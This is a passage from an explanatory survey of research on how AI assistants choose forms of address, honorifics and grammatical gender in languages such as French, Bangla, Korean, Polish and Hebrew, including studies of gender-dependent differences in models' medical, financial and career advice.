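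Chance is another possible explanation. Dividing 284 people by language, gender and form leaves about 35 in each group, so the estimates are rough. For French-speaking women who read *tu*, the drop over 40 years could plausibly be anything from 0.4 to 4.9 points. The researchers had predicted that age and gender would matter, but they hadn't predicted the direction. When they compared the groups in pairs and corrected for the number of comparisons, every reliable difference involved French-speaking women who read *vous*, so the German men's reactions to *du* and *Sie* did not differ reliably.

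Ollier and colleagues recommend that a chatbot learn a user's age and gender early in the conversation and adapt its form of address. This would be strange in French, where the assistant would have to find out the user's gender to choose a pronoun, such as *vous*, that doesn't show it. Their result is hardly certain enough to justify collecting the information.

The experiment also covers only a first meeting of a few minutes, in which participants answered by pressing buttons. The researchers point out that the right form may change as people keep using a chatbot, as it does between people.

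### Copying the user's form

An assistant could avoid judging the relationship by answering in whichever form the user chose. A French user who writes *peux-tu* ("can you") would get *tu*, and one who writes *pouvez-vous* would get *vous*. People often adapt their speech to their listener, and psychologists have found that this tends to make them better liked.

Ungruh and colleagues tested the idea with 48 people, mostly students and researchers in computing. They used English, so the styles differed in wording, not pronouns. For example, "Good day, I am pleased to meet you" was formal, and "Hey, cool to meet you" was informal. Each participant held four short interviews with a character, reading scripted questions in one of the two styles while the character answered in the same style or the other. Half the participants saw an animated face, and the other half heard only a voice.

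Matching did not significantly affect how human the character seemed, the feeling that somebody was present, or rapport. When Ungruh and colleagues asked people at the end which interview they had liked best, 30 chose one with matching styles and 18 chose one without. This is weak evidence of a preference, because random choices would produce a split at least that uneven about 11% of the time. The order of the interviews seems to have mattered more, since 20 people chose the last one and only one chose the first.

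Participants who spoke informally didn't clearly prefer an informal assistant, either. All but three participants described their everyday speech as more informal than formal, yet 25 of them preferred an interview in which the character spoke formally, and 23 preferred one in which it spoke informally. Some found slang in a robotic voice funny.

Matching a user's pronoun can cause problems that matching their style in English does not. It works when the relationship is mutual, as between two strangers who say *Sie* or two colleagues who say *du*. When one speaker has more power, the correct reply to T may be V. If a retired teacher in Dhaka writes *tumi* to an assistant, she may be speaking as an elder to a junior, and replying with *tumi* would then treat her as an equal. Copying *tui* would be riskier still, since people use it for insults as well as for intimacy.

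Users may also choose a form for a machine that they would not choose for a person. Someone may type *tu* to a chatbot because showing respect to software seems absurd, not because they want it to call them *tu*. Many messages also contain no form to copy. In their study of Korean car assistants, discussed below, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) included short keyword commands among their test questions because drivers talk to their cars that way.

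Copying the user's form of "you" is a poor rule for Bangla, but it still seems reasonable in French and German once a user has clearly chosen a form, because adults who speak these languages mostly use the same form with each other. The assistant is guessing from evidence about this particular user, which is better than guessing from their age.

### Three words for "you" in Bangla

BanglaSocialBench tests whether a model can choose the right pronoun when it knows the relationship between two people. Six native speakers who have always lived in Bangladesh wrote its 1,719 items. Some cover kinship and social customs, but 590 are about pronouns: 200 scenes from everyday social life, 140 from families, 100 each from offices and universities, and 50 from hospitals. A scene gives details such as the speakers' ages and gender, the place and the purpose of the conversation, and the model chooses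 between *apni*, *tumi* and *tui*.

Sometimes two forms would be acceptable, so the annotators could name a second pronoun besides the best one. They did so for 157 items, and the researchers counted either answer as correct. Somebody guessing at random would be right a third of the time on the other 433 items and two thirds of the time on these:

(433 × 1/3 + 157 × 2/3) / 590 = 42.2%

Sijan and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and 2025 with instructions entirely in Bangla. Their main scores for address combine the pronoun questions with 392 four-choice questions about titles and kinship words. Guessing would score 25% on the four-choice questions and about 35% on the whole set. Llama 3 8B scored 46%, DeepSeek V3.1 65%, Claude Sonnet 4 75%, GPT-4o 79% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 81%. The best models did much better than guessing but still got about one question in five wrong.

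When the models chose a wrong pronoun, it was usually too polite. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B often answered *apni* where native speakers wanted *tumi* or *tui*, while overly familiar pronouns were rare in every model family. The mistakes were concentrated in informal settings and where an older person speaks to a younger one. A model that always answered *apni* would fail in those same places and do well whenever a younger person speaks to an older one.

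The mix of scenes may explain part of this imbalance. A model cannot be too polite in a scene that calls for *apni*, or too familiar in one that calls for *tui*, so the balance of errors depends on how often each form is correct. The errors are also concentrated in particular kinds of scene, which is better evidence that some models lean towards *apni* by default.

The researchers suspect that the models learned from too much formal Bangla, since formal writing and translations are easier to collect than family conversations. The wording of the prompt may also affect formality. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026), which covers 12 languages, two models gave less formal advice when told to act as a native speaker of a language than when they generated the advice in that language. That study measured general style, not pronouns, but it suggests that a model can depart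 from its usual level of formality in a language.

Sijan and colleagues also examined how certain the models were. For six models they obtained the probabilities of the three answers and rescaled them to add up to one, so that

P(*apni*) = p(*apni*) / (p(*apni*) + p(*tumi*) + p(*tui*))

and likewise for the other two. On the 157 items with two acceptable pronouns, one would expect a model to divide its probability between them at least some of the time. For five of the six models, the likeliest pronoun had a median probability of 1.00, the same as on items with a single right answer. The exception was Llama 3 8B, the weakest model in the test, at 0.54.

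A model this certain would give the same pronoun nearly every time, even if the software drew its answers at random instead of always taking the most likely one. Its answers may still be good, because the annotators ranked one pronoun above the other, and high certainty may be reasonable when a model is asked for the appropriate form. Models may also answer multiple-choice questions differently from how they write, as people do. But the result means that a developer cannot use the model's certainty to detect when either pronoun could fit and the assistant should ask.

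Bangla speakers often address people respectfully with a kinship word, such as *bhai* ("brother"), *apa* ("elder sister") or *chacha* ("uncle"), even when talking to strangers. Some of these words differ between Muslims and Hindus, so to sound warm, an assistant may have to guess the user's religion. Eleven of the 12 models made significantly more mistakes in one direction than the other, mostly by using a Muslim word where the scene or a name suggested a Hindu family. Each model made only 24 to 65 such mistakes.

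All the items in BanglaSocialBench concern people speaking to each other, not an assistant addressing its user, so a model could get every item right and still address its user incorrectly. The test is more informative about messages that an assistant drafts. If a Bangladeshi grandmother asks for a birthday message to her grandson, the assistant has to choose the pronoun an older person would use for a younger one at home, and the models did worst in this kind of scene.

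### Keeping to one Korean speech level

*LoCar*, by Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026) at the Korean university KAIST and BMW, is the closest thing to a test of how an assistant addresses a user. They had 11 models answer drivers' questions about navigation and the car itself, and told the models which of three speech levels to use: *hae* (intimate), *haeyo* (ordinary polite) or *hapsyo* (formal). The test therefore shows whether a model can keep to a level, not whether it would choose a suitable one.

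| Model | *hae* | *haeyo* | *hapsyo* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 86% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99% | 81% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 83% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 20% | 73% |
| Average of all 11 | 85% | 47% | 65% |

The models were rarely impolite, and most of their mistakes came from mixing the two polite levels, ending one sentence in *-yo* and the next in *-nida*. The five models from the Korean companies Naver, LG, Kakao and Upstage kept to *haeyo* 27% of the time on average, compared with 64% for the other six, though several of the Korean models are fairly small.

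These scores count a whole reply as a failure if even one sentence is at the wrong level. A model that gets each sentence right 90% of the time would pass only 59% of five-sentence replies, assuming its mistakes are independent. Many drivers would probably not mind a mix of the two polite levels, because Koreans often mix them in conversation. Mixing matters more to a carmaker that wants its assistant to speak consistently. A slip from *haeyo* into *hae* would be more serious, because it would make a polite assistant sound overfamiliar.

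Jeong and colleagues describe *haeyo* as a frequent default for current AI assistants, with *hapsyo* better suited to greetings and safety alerts. The 11 models were therefore least reliable at keeping to the level that assistants are most likely to need.

Language models had the same difficulty when judging other models' replies. On average, eight candidate judges agreed with human annotators on the speech level 69% of the time. Agreement rose to 94% after the researchers added a simple check that looks at the last syllables of each sentence and rejects any reply with an ending from the wrong level. The gain was largest for *hapsyo*, from 56% to 97%. People also found that level the hardest, and agreed with one another less about it than about *hae* or *haeyo*.

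The check improved the judging but not the replies. However, a developer could run it on an assistant's reply before sending it, and ask for a new version if the reply fails. The check would not work in languages that mark politeness in other places.

Javanese speakers change many of their words to show different levels of respect. "To eat", for example, is *mangan* in plain speech, *nedha* in polite speech and *dhahar* when the person eating deserves particular respect. The choice depends on the status of the speaker, the listener and the person they are talking about. In *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?*, Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Unggah-Ungguh, after the Javanese name for this etiquette. Among other tasks, models had to translate between Indonesian and specific levels of Javanese, and write conversations in which the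 level suited the speakers' social roles. The models struggled with most levels and favoured certain ones.

*LoraxBench* (2025), a collection of tests for 20 Indonesian languages, also separates formal from casual text in Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese. It compares how well models do tasks such as translation and question answering in each register, but it doesn't test which register they would choose for a user.

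GPT-5.1, from November 2025, is among the newest models in these tests, and the Bangla results stop a few months earlier. Models from late 2026 may well control speech levels better. No published test seems to measure which level a current assistant picks for a user who gives it no hint.

### Respect for people who are absent

Hindi and Bangla speakers also must choose how much respect to show a person they are writing about. Mukherjee and colleagues studied this choice in the opening paragraphs of more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles in each language, nearly all of them about people. GPT-4o labelled the pronouns and verbs as honorific or not, and its labels matched those of native speakers on 93% of a Hindi sample and 85% of a Bangla one.

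Honorific forms appeared in 86.6% of the Bangla articles and 77.9% of the Hindi ones. In both languages, men received them more often than women. The difference was small in Bangla (about 88% for men and 85% for women) and larger in Hindi (82% for men and 68% for women). Malala Yousafzai, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, gets honorific forms in her Bangla article and ordinary ones in her Hindi article.

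Factors other than gender could explain some of the difference. Writers in both languages also used fewer honorifics for people who were young, infamous or foreign. The gap between men and women remained in a statistical model that controlled for these traits, but the researchers had no data on social class or region and left profession out of their analysis. If Hindi Wikipedia has more articles about actresses and fewer about women judges, for instance, that could explain part of the gap.

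Mukherjee and colleagues found mixed evidence that language models, which learn from Wikipedia, repeat this pattern. They asked six models to write paragraphs about people with given characteristics, either directly in Hindi or Bangla or first in English and then in translation. When GPT-4o wrote about named people, it was no more likely to use honorifics for men than for women in either language. Qwen 2.5 was more likely to use them for men in Hindi. These results do not support a general claim that models show women less respect.

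The task made a much larger difference. The table gives the share of honorific forms for named people.

| | Wikipedia | GPT-4o, writing directly | GPT-4o, translating its own English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 77.9% | 61.2% | 56.1% |
| Bangla | 86.6% | 85.3% | 48.8% |

Llama 3.1 8B fell even further in Bangla, from 99.6% to 49.8%. English "he" and "she" do not show respect, so a model that translates them has to add it, and these models often failed to. Models' Bangla can therefore be too polite in one task, as with the tendency towards *apni* in BanglaSocialBench, and not polite enough in another.

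### Whether the most polite form is a safe default

If an assistant cannot tell which form a user expects, it could always use a polite one. The usual argument for this is that unwanted familiarity offends people more than unwanted formality does. Suppose that a share *q* of users expect the polite form, that excessive familiarity does harm *F* and that excessive formality does harm *S* (for stiffness). The polite form is then the better default if

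*q* × *F* > (1 − *q*) × *S*, which means *q* > *S* / (*F* + *S*)

If wrongly using the familiar form is four times as harmful as wrongly using the polite form, the polite form is the better default as long as more than one user in five expects it. It can therefore be the right choice even where most people prefer *du*.

Nobody has measured these harms for an assistant. The Swiss experiment found no overall difference between the forms, so neither seems to do much damage in a short first conversation. The German results fit the argument fairly well, since only *Sie* was acceptable at every age. The older French-speaking men who disliked *vous* are a counterexample, if that result is real.

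A polite default also treats users alike, and the assistant doesn't have to collect their age or study their writing for signs of status. In Hindi and Bangla texts about other people, using honorifics for everybody would immediately remove the difference between men and women. Mukherjee and colleagues found in a pilot study that newspapers in these languages already use honorifics for nearly everyone they write about, partly because of editorial rules.

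A sensible default is the polite form that adult strangers normally use with each other, such as *vous*, *Sie*, *apni* or *haeyo*. A more formal one can sound out of place. A Korean assistant that used the more formal *hapsyo* instead of *haeyo* for every recipe would sound like an announcer. Adding as much respect as possible can even be ungrammatical. Javanese speakers use *dhahar* ("eat") for a respected person but never for themselves, and Korean speakers do not put the honorific *-si-* in verbs about themselves.

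Even the polite form can be wrong. Bengali *apni* sounds odd when addressed to a child, and children may well use a homework assistant. Formality between people who know each other well can also suggest coldness or anger, so a form that was cautious on the first day may seem unfriendly after a year. A user who has asked for *tu* and then gets *vous* in a new conversation could reasonably wonder what has changed.

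The assistant also cannot apply the default to texts it writes on someone else's behalf. The grandmother's birthday message needs a familiar pronoun, however politely the assistant addresses the grandmother. In texts about other people, using or omitting an honorific can express a judgement of them. Neither Hindi nor Bangla Wikipedia uses honorifics for Reginald Dyer, the British officer responsible for the 1919 massacre at Jallianwala Bagh in Amritsar, and many readers would take an honorific there as a tribute. When two native speakers of each language were asked how they would write about 100 of the people in the Wikipedia sample, they chose honorific forms 81% of the time in Hindi and 91% in Bangla.

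The ordinary polite form is probably the best choice for a first reply to an unknown adult in most of these languages. Polish is harder because its polite address marks gender even where the familiar form does not. An assistant that says *masz rację* ("you are right") risks being too familiar, but the polite version requires a choice between *ma pan rację*, to a man, and *ma pani rację*, to a woman. The wrong choice is likely to offend more than the familiar form would.

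## First-person forms: what users reveal and what assistants write

An assistant that needs a gendered form for a Polish user can often tell which one to use from the user's own messages. To say "I was tired", a woman writes *byłam zmęczona* and a man writes *byłem zmęczony*. In Hindi, she writes *main thaki hui thi* and he writes *main thaka hua tha*. In Hebrew, the verb is the same for both, but the adjective is *ayefa* for her and *ayef* for him. The English sentence doesn't show the speaker's gender. The assistant also needs gendered first-person forms when it drafts a message for the user to send and when it writes about itself.

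### What a user's verbs reveal

How soon users reveal their gender depends on the tense they write in. Polish and Russian speakers reveal it in the past tense, Hebrew speakers mostly in the present, and Hindi speakers in both. In Hebrew, men and women both write *khashavti* for "I thought", but for "I think" a man writes *ani khoshev* and a woman writes *ani khoshevet*.

These forms are much better evidence than a first name or a hobby, because users choose them to describe themselves. They can still mislead, since the user may have pasted in a friend's letter, be writing dialogue for a novel, or be a learner who mixes up the endings.

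A model may also give the evidence too little weight. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that stereotyped topics led every model tested to assume a gender that conflicted with the one a user had stated. In one example, Gemma 2 9B took a man for a woman after he discussed clothing design. A Polish man would repeat his masculine endings throughout such a conversation, which might prevent the mistake.

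### Matching the form and changing the answer

An assistant can use this clue to choose its own endings, so that a user who wrote *byłam zmęczona* gets *miałaś rację* ("you were right", to a woman). It can also use the clue to change the content of its reply, for example by suggesting a lower salary target.

Matching the user's form is usually right, because the reply needs one ending or the other and the user has just shown which one they use for themselves. A masculine default is harder to defend here than on a poster, whose readers are unknown. Matching also doesn't require the assistant to assume anything about what women or men want.

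Changing the substance of the answer is usually wrong, because the user did not offer their gender as a reason for anything. Someone who writes "I'm a 38-year-old woman" in English has chosen to mention it, and a reader may reasonably take it as relevant. A Polish speaker who writes *zarobiłam* ("I earned") had to use a gendered ending. If that ending changed the investment advice, she would get a different answer from an English speaker who asked the same question without revealing their gender.

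Developers can check whether a user's grammatical gender affects an assistant's advice by sending the same question many times with masculine endings and many times with feminine ones. The two sets of replies should give the same advice and differ only in the words that agree with the user's gender.

### When gender matters to the answer

Some answers should depend on whether the user is a man or a woman. For example, American prescribing guidance for the sleeping pill zolpidem sets a lower starting dose for women. If a careful doctor who didn't know the patient's gender would ask, the assistant should ask or cover both cases in every language, since the answer depends on gender for English speakers too.

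Even then, a verb ending shows only how people refer to themselves, while the doctor often needs a fact about the body. A transgender man may write in the masculine and be pregnant. Asking about pregnancy is safer than inferring the answer from *byłem*.

Models change medical advice according to gender, sometimes drastically. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) tested three models on identical neurological symptoms, varying the patient's stated age and gender. The table shows how many of the 30 replies in each case advised going to the emergency room.

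| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23% | 97% | 67% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Man, 38 | 33% | 100% | 93% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73% |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 17% | 100% | 100% |

At 65, the difference between men and women disappeared. The models rated the symptoms as about equally severe in every case, so the gap came from the causes they inferred. Inferring different causes can be legitimate, since some diseases are more common in one sex. But a less likely cause can still be an emergency, and it is hard to see what would justify sending 97% of young men to hospital but only 7% of young women.

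The last row matters most for gendered languages. GPT-5.4-mini always recommended the emergency room when a 38-year-old gave no gender, but did so only 73% of the time for a woman. An English-speaking woman could therefore get more cautious advice by leaving her gender out, but a Polish woman would probably reveal hers through her verb endings when describing what she was doing as the symptoms began. The experiment didn't test whether a verb ending has the same effect as an explicit statement of gender.

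Leaving the decision to the model is risky, because models are inconsistent about when gender matters. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), models judged whether a patient's gender was relevant to a clinical case and whether it was necessary. Anything necessary must also be relevant, yet in one set of answers about lung medicine, gender was "relevant" in 22.2% of cases and "necessary" in 44.4%. Letting models abstain doesn't help much either. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) found that models allowed to abstain labelled patients' sex less often, but their diagnoses still differed.

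### Advice about money and work

The best-known early result outside medicine is about investment advice. In *Implicit bias in LLMs*, Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav (2024) sent 2,400 requests for financial advice to GPT-4. The requests mentioned a stereotypically male or female profession but never stated the user's gender. Users with stereotypically female professions got advice that was less risky, more focused on preventing losses, and simpler and more patronising in tone. Professions also differ in pay and job security, which can justify different advice, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of gender.

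In *The Worth of a “Wo”*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) asked 33 models from five companies for investment advice, varying only whether the prompt said "man" or "woman". On average, the models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less of their money into share funds than men. The gap persisted across companies and model generations. It shrank when the prompt contained more information about the investor, but did not disappear.

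The loss is small for any one woman, but there is no reason for her to bear it. If shares earned four percentage points a year more than the alternative, the gap would reduce her return by 0.018 × 4 = 0.07 points a year, leaving her with about 2% less after thirty years.

Career advice follows a similar pattern. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, had four leading models advise male and female job candidates on negotiating with an employer. The models recommended lower salary targets for women than for men. They also put more weight on flexibility, caregiving and well-being when advising women, and on pay, mobility and advancement when advising men. These differences closely matched what people in a separate survey associated with caregivers and breadwinners.

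*When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no decisions about people, and five were more likely to give the favourable answer to a woman than to a man, by at most 1.5 percentage points.

### Style, names and verb endings

A user's writing style can also suggest their gender. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, collected 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One had more features that linguists have found more often in women's English, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was more direct. Four mostly older models, including GPT-4 and Gemma 2 27B, then answered both versions.

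Requests written in the style associated with women generally led to plainer and less formal documents. The effect was strongest for emails and job applications. The documents' politeness hardly changed, even though the requests themselves differed greatly in politeness.

In a second experiment, the researchers added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name. The name had almost no effect on the documents, while the style had about the same effect as before. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a small Llama model. The classifiers identified the style of the request with 98.8% accuracy and the gender of the name with 71.7%.

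Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may use style as a proxy for gender. The result for names counts somewhat against this, because a model that wrote differently for women should respond at least a little to "Sign off as Mary". Perhaps a hesitant, chatty request leads to a plainer document, whoever wrote it. The researchers also checked whether models were mirroring the request, and found that measures such as its length and readability each explained at most 34% of the variation in the same measure of the reply. Simple copying therefore doesn't fully explain the replies, but this doesn't show that gender explains the rest. If women write hesitant, chatty requests more often, they would be at a disadvantage under either explanation.

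Other evidence suggests that names matter little. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is judging you based on your name* describes an older OpenAI study in which users' names changed ChatGPT-4o's answers in very few situations.

The experiment closest to the Polish *zarobiłam* example is in an appendix to *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to false statements. In each prompt, a student asking for search terms or a professor asking for academic papers repeats a false claim about a subject such as astronomy. The Hindi prompts had masculine and feminine versions, which differed in words such as *karta* and *karti* ("do"). In German, only the professor's prompts differed, using *ein Professor* for a man and *eine Professorin* for a woman.

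The researchers counted phrases in which seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted, questioned, praised or confirmed the claim. They describe the results for the masculine and feminine versions as "very similar or the same". This eases the concern that models might correct men and flatter women, but the count does not measure whether the search terms and papers were equally good.

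Real conversations may also differ from these matched prompts. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of AI companions, found that GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs more often than with men's. However, the women and men may have expressed different beliefs. The Hindi and German experiment rules out this explanation by keeping the claim the same.

### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they first seem to. The clearest differences by gender alone appeared when the prompt stated the gender outright and the question concerned symptoms, money or careers, which are all subjects of common gender stereotypes. Such stereotypes have much less bearing on a question about sunspots. In the name experiment, the user asked for a document signed with a particular name, which didn't have to be the user's own.

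Professions and writing styles had larger or more varied effects, but both carry information besides gender. A model that ignored gender could still respond to a profession's likely income or to the tone of a request. Removing names and pronouns from prompts would therefore leave much of this inequality in place.

It is unclear whether a verb ending affects models more like the explicit word "woman" or more like a signature. A single ending is less conspicuous than the word, and models may have learned from ordinary text that it rarely matters to the subject. But a Polish user repeats it in nearly every sentence about the past. Researchers could test this by repeating Foltyn and Olsson's experiment in Polish, with *zarobiłem* or *zarobiłam* as the only difference. The Hindi and German result is too narrow to assume that they would find no effect.

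### Text in the user's voice

The documents in Van Koevering and Field's experiment go out under the user's name, so the user's colleagues and employers see any difference in quality. In many languages they also see the gender the assistant chose for "I".

Popović, Lapshinova-Koltunski and Göldner (2025), in *Did I (she) or I (he) buy this?*, studied this choice by having GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B and Mistral Large translate 196 English Amazon reviews into Croatian and Russian. One prompt asked only for a translation, and the other added "using gender neutral form for the first person". Native speakers trained in linguistics then labelled each translation by hand.

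With the simple prompt, masculine forms dominated in both languages. Croatian translations had more forms that combined both genders, such as *dobio/la* ("I received"), and Russian translations had more feminine forms. The older GPT-3.5, which the team had tested earlier, produced more combined forms than GPT-4o mini.

The second prompt increased the number of combined forms for every model. GPT-4o mini changed the most, though about 20% of its translations still used a single gender, usually the masculine. Popović and colleagues chart the error rates without giving figures, but they describe the share of fully correct combined forms as still relatively low. GPT-4o mini made more errors in these forms in Croatian than in Russian. The table gives examples, with the Russian in Latin letters.

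| Output | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| *ya bylo tak vzvolnovano* | "I was so excited" is in the neuter, as if an object had written it |
| *dobio/la svoj i jako sam ljut* | "I received mine" covers both genders, but "I am very angry" is masculine |
| *upravo dobijem svoj* | The model avoided the gendered past tense and wrote "I just get mine" |
| *dobio/la svoj/u* | The word for "mine" refers to the product, which has only one gender |
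| *propustil(ya)* | "I missed" has an ending that does not exist |
| *Ya (oni) vysoko rekomenduyu* | "I (they) highly recommend" |

The wording of the prompt may have caused some of these errors, since "gender neutral form" sounds like the name of the neuter gender. Popović and colleagues recommend giving the model examples of the desired forms and telling it not to use the neuter, the plural or a different tense, but they did not test whether this works.

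Rewording avoided a gendered "I" in very few reviews. Over 95% of the translations without a gendered "I" came from reviews that contained no past tense or adjective that would require one. A model could sometimes replace "I would recommend", which is gendered in Croatian and Russian, with the ungendered "I recommend". But a review is mostly about what somebody bought and thought of it, which is hard to say in either language without a gendered word. Russian even has different words for a married man (*zhenat*) and a married woman (*zamuzhem*). One translation gave both words and then continued with a masculine verb.

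Avoiding gender is much easier in English. *ProText* (2026) gives examples in which models rewrote first-person English posts in the third person without adding a gender. In one, a model referred to a person about to marry a woman called Joselyn as a "local resident".

Popović and colleagues treat the combined form as the best solution because they don't know who wrote the reviews. The combined form is less suitable for an assistant's draft, because "I bought" with two endings looks strange in a text by one person, and that person knows which ending is right. Often the request contains the right ending. A Polish user who asks *Napisz szefowi, że byłam chora* ("Write to my boss that I was ill") has already supplied both feminine words that the email needs, *byłam* and *chora*.

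The assistant should match the gender of the draft's "I", even if the user's gender is different, as when a mother asks for a letter in her son's name. A request in English for a letter in Croatian gives no grammatical clue to the writer's gender, and a wrong guess is more serious there because the user may be unable to proofread the result. The recipient may conclude that the sender didn't write the letter. For a transgender user, the wrong gendered ending could also reveal something they had not told the recipient.

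### The assistant's own "I"

When an assistant writes about itself, it has to choose between masculine and feminine forms in the same tenses as a user does, but there is no person whose gender determines the choice. Examples are the Polish *sprawdziłem* or *sprawdziłam* ("I checked") and the Hebrew *ani yakhol* or *ani yekhola* ("I can").

No published study seems to have counted which gendered forms current assistants use for themselves in Hebrew, Polish, Russian or Hindi, or how often they switch between them. EuroGEST uses first-person sentences to measure which traits models associate with male and female speakers, but the speaker in them isn't the assistant. Some Spanish-speaking users have complained that ChatGPT uses the masculine *encantado* ("delighted") for itself, but this evidence is only anecdotal.

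Dawidek (2026), in *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish*, argues that a model has no stable grammatical "I" and has to reconstruct one from the context, so it may copy the user's gender or shift between genders. Her data concern how software splits Polish words into pieces, and she says that examining the claim would require a separate study of long conversations.

The claim is plausible. An assistant's earlier replies should help keep its grammatical gender consistent within a conversation, but not across separate ones. A user who writes *byłam* ("I was") and *zrobiłam* ("I did") also adds feminine first-person verbs to the context, which could influence the assistant's own verb forms. Researchers could measure this by having an assistant report on its work in a thousand Polish conversations, half with users who write in the feminine and half with users who write in the masculine.

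Developers don't appear to have published a rule for the grammatical gender of an assistant's "I". *AI and gender* (Hullin, 2023) and El Cronista's *¿ChatGPT es hombre o mujer?* both report that ChatGPT said it had no gender when journalists asked. That answer is enough in English, but in Polish an assistant can deny having a gender and then write *pomyliłem się* ("I made a mistake") in the masculine. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a grammatical form can be a mere convention, but a reader may still draw conclusions from the masculine form.

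Some evidence suggests that readers infer an assistant's gender from the first-person forms it uses. Japanese verbs don't mark gender, but Japanese has many words for "I", some of which sound masculine or feminine. *Silver-Tongued and Sundry* (2024) varied the word that ChatGPT used for itself, and people's impressions of its gender changed as expected in both regions studied. A Polish verb ending may be less noticeable than a pronoun, but it conveys gender more explicitly.

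### Masculine, feminine, neuter or none

The nouns that describe an AI assistant differ in gender, so they don't settle which first-person forms it should use. In Polish, *model językowy* ("language model") is masculine and *sztuczna inteligencja* ("artificial intelligence") is feminine. In Russian, the usual term for artificial intelligence is masculine and the word for a neural network is feminine.

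The main argument for the masculine is that readers are least likely to notice it, because it is the usual default. But it may strengthen an association between expertise and men. Trinity College Dublin's *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (2025) notes that people typically perceive ChatGPT as male unless its emotional support or other stereotypically feminine abilities are prominent.

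Even a deliberately neutral style can seem slightly masculine. In *A Cracked Mirror*, Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026) had 1,060 American adults chat in English with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5, and rate each conversation from 0 (very masculine) to 6 (very feminine). When the researchers had told a model to be "neither masculine nor feminine", the average rating was 2.73, a little below the midpoint of 3. An ordinary assistant, without instructions about gender, may give a different impression.

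Feminine forms would counteract this lean, but evidence about AI presented as female gives reason for caution. Companies have long given voice assistants female voices, partly on the grounds that users prefer them, especially for support. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project, objects that this presents women as always available and submissive. UTS's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026) adds the concern that habitual abuse of such assistants could spread to life offline. In an experiment described on the Trinity page, participants tended to exploit AI partners labelled female. This evidence doesn't prove that feminine forms would do the same harm, because it concerns voices, names and labels, which are more prominent than an occasional verb ending.

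Alternating between masculine and feminine forms would avoid permanently associating an assistant with either gender. Costa, Ribas and Carvalhais (2023), in *I'm a virtual assistant so I don't have pronouns*, consider diverse and fluid genders for assistants, as well as neutrality. Switching within a conversation would look like a grammatical mistake in Polish. Choosing at random for each new conversation would be grammatical, but regular users would notice, since the chance that ten conversations all have the same gender is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in 500. Choosing by topic would be worse, because an assistant that used feminine forms for heartbreak and masculine forms for programming would reinforce the stereotypes that alternation should weaken.

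The neuter deserves more consideration for assistants than for the product reviews. Popović and colleagues counted it as an error because a person had written each review, and calling a person "it" can be offensive. That objection doesn't apply to software in the same way. They also mention that some characters in Russian fairy tales speak of themselves in the neuter, so an assistant that did so might sound like a fairy-tale character. For Polish, Localazy's *5 ways to use inclusive language in IT and software localization* describes a set of "postgender" forms that the novelist Jacek Dukaj invented for post-human characters. These suit an AI assistant well, but many users would have to learn them.

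Avoiding gender is easier for an assistant than for a product reviewer, because an assistant says much less about its own past. A Polish assistant can write *mój błąd* ("my mistake") instead of *pomyliłem się*, and a Hindi one can write *maine galti ki* ("I made a mistake"), where the verb agrees with *galti* ("mistake"). For Hebrew, UX Content Collective's *The international guide to gender inclusive writing* recommends first-person past and future forms for app text, including *esmakh* ("I would be glad"), which an assistant can also use to offer help. Writers who avoid gender risk leaving out the person altogether. "A mistake occurred" is a worse apology than "my mistake" because it omits who made the mistake.

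The most defensible policy is probably to use ungendered wording where it sounds natural and the same gendered form everywhere else, whatever the user's gender or the topic. Current evidence doesn't show whether that form should be masculine or feminine.

A developer who picks a grammatical gender for the assistant should specify the verb forms rather than tell the model that it is a man or a woman, because telling it so could also change some models' medical advice. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* assigned models a gender and then tested whether they labelled a patient's gender as relevant. In neurology, Llama 3.1 8B did so in 33.3% of cases as a man, 0% as a woman and 50% with no assigned gender, while GPT-4.1 did so in 16.7% of cases under all three conditions.

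## Asking, avoiding, showing both forms or storing a preference

An assistant can often tell which forms to use from a user's own verbs, but a conversation may start without any. Someone who types *przepis na żurek* ("recipe for sour rye soup") in Polish hasn't revealed their gender. The assistant can avoid gendered forms, which makes sentences stiffer; show more than one form, which makes the text longer; look up a stored preference, which requires keeping data; or ask, which interrupts the user.

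### Avoiding gendered forms

Wording that avoids the choice between forms requires no information about the user. The Android Developers guide *Personalize your app's UI with grammatical gender* gives an example in French. To confirm a subscription, an app can show *Vous êtes abonné à…* to a man or *Vous êtes abonnée à…* to a woman. The neutral version, *Abonnement à… activé* ("Subscription to … enabled"), also changes the tone, because it reports an event instead of addressing the user.

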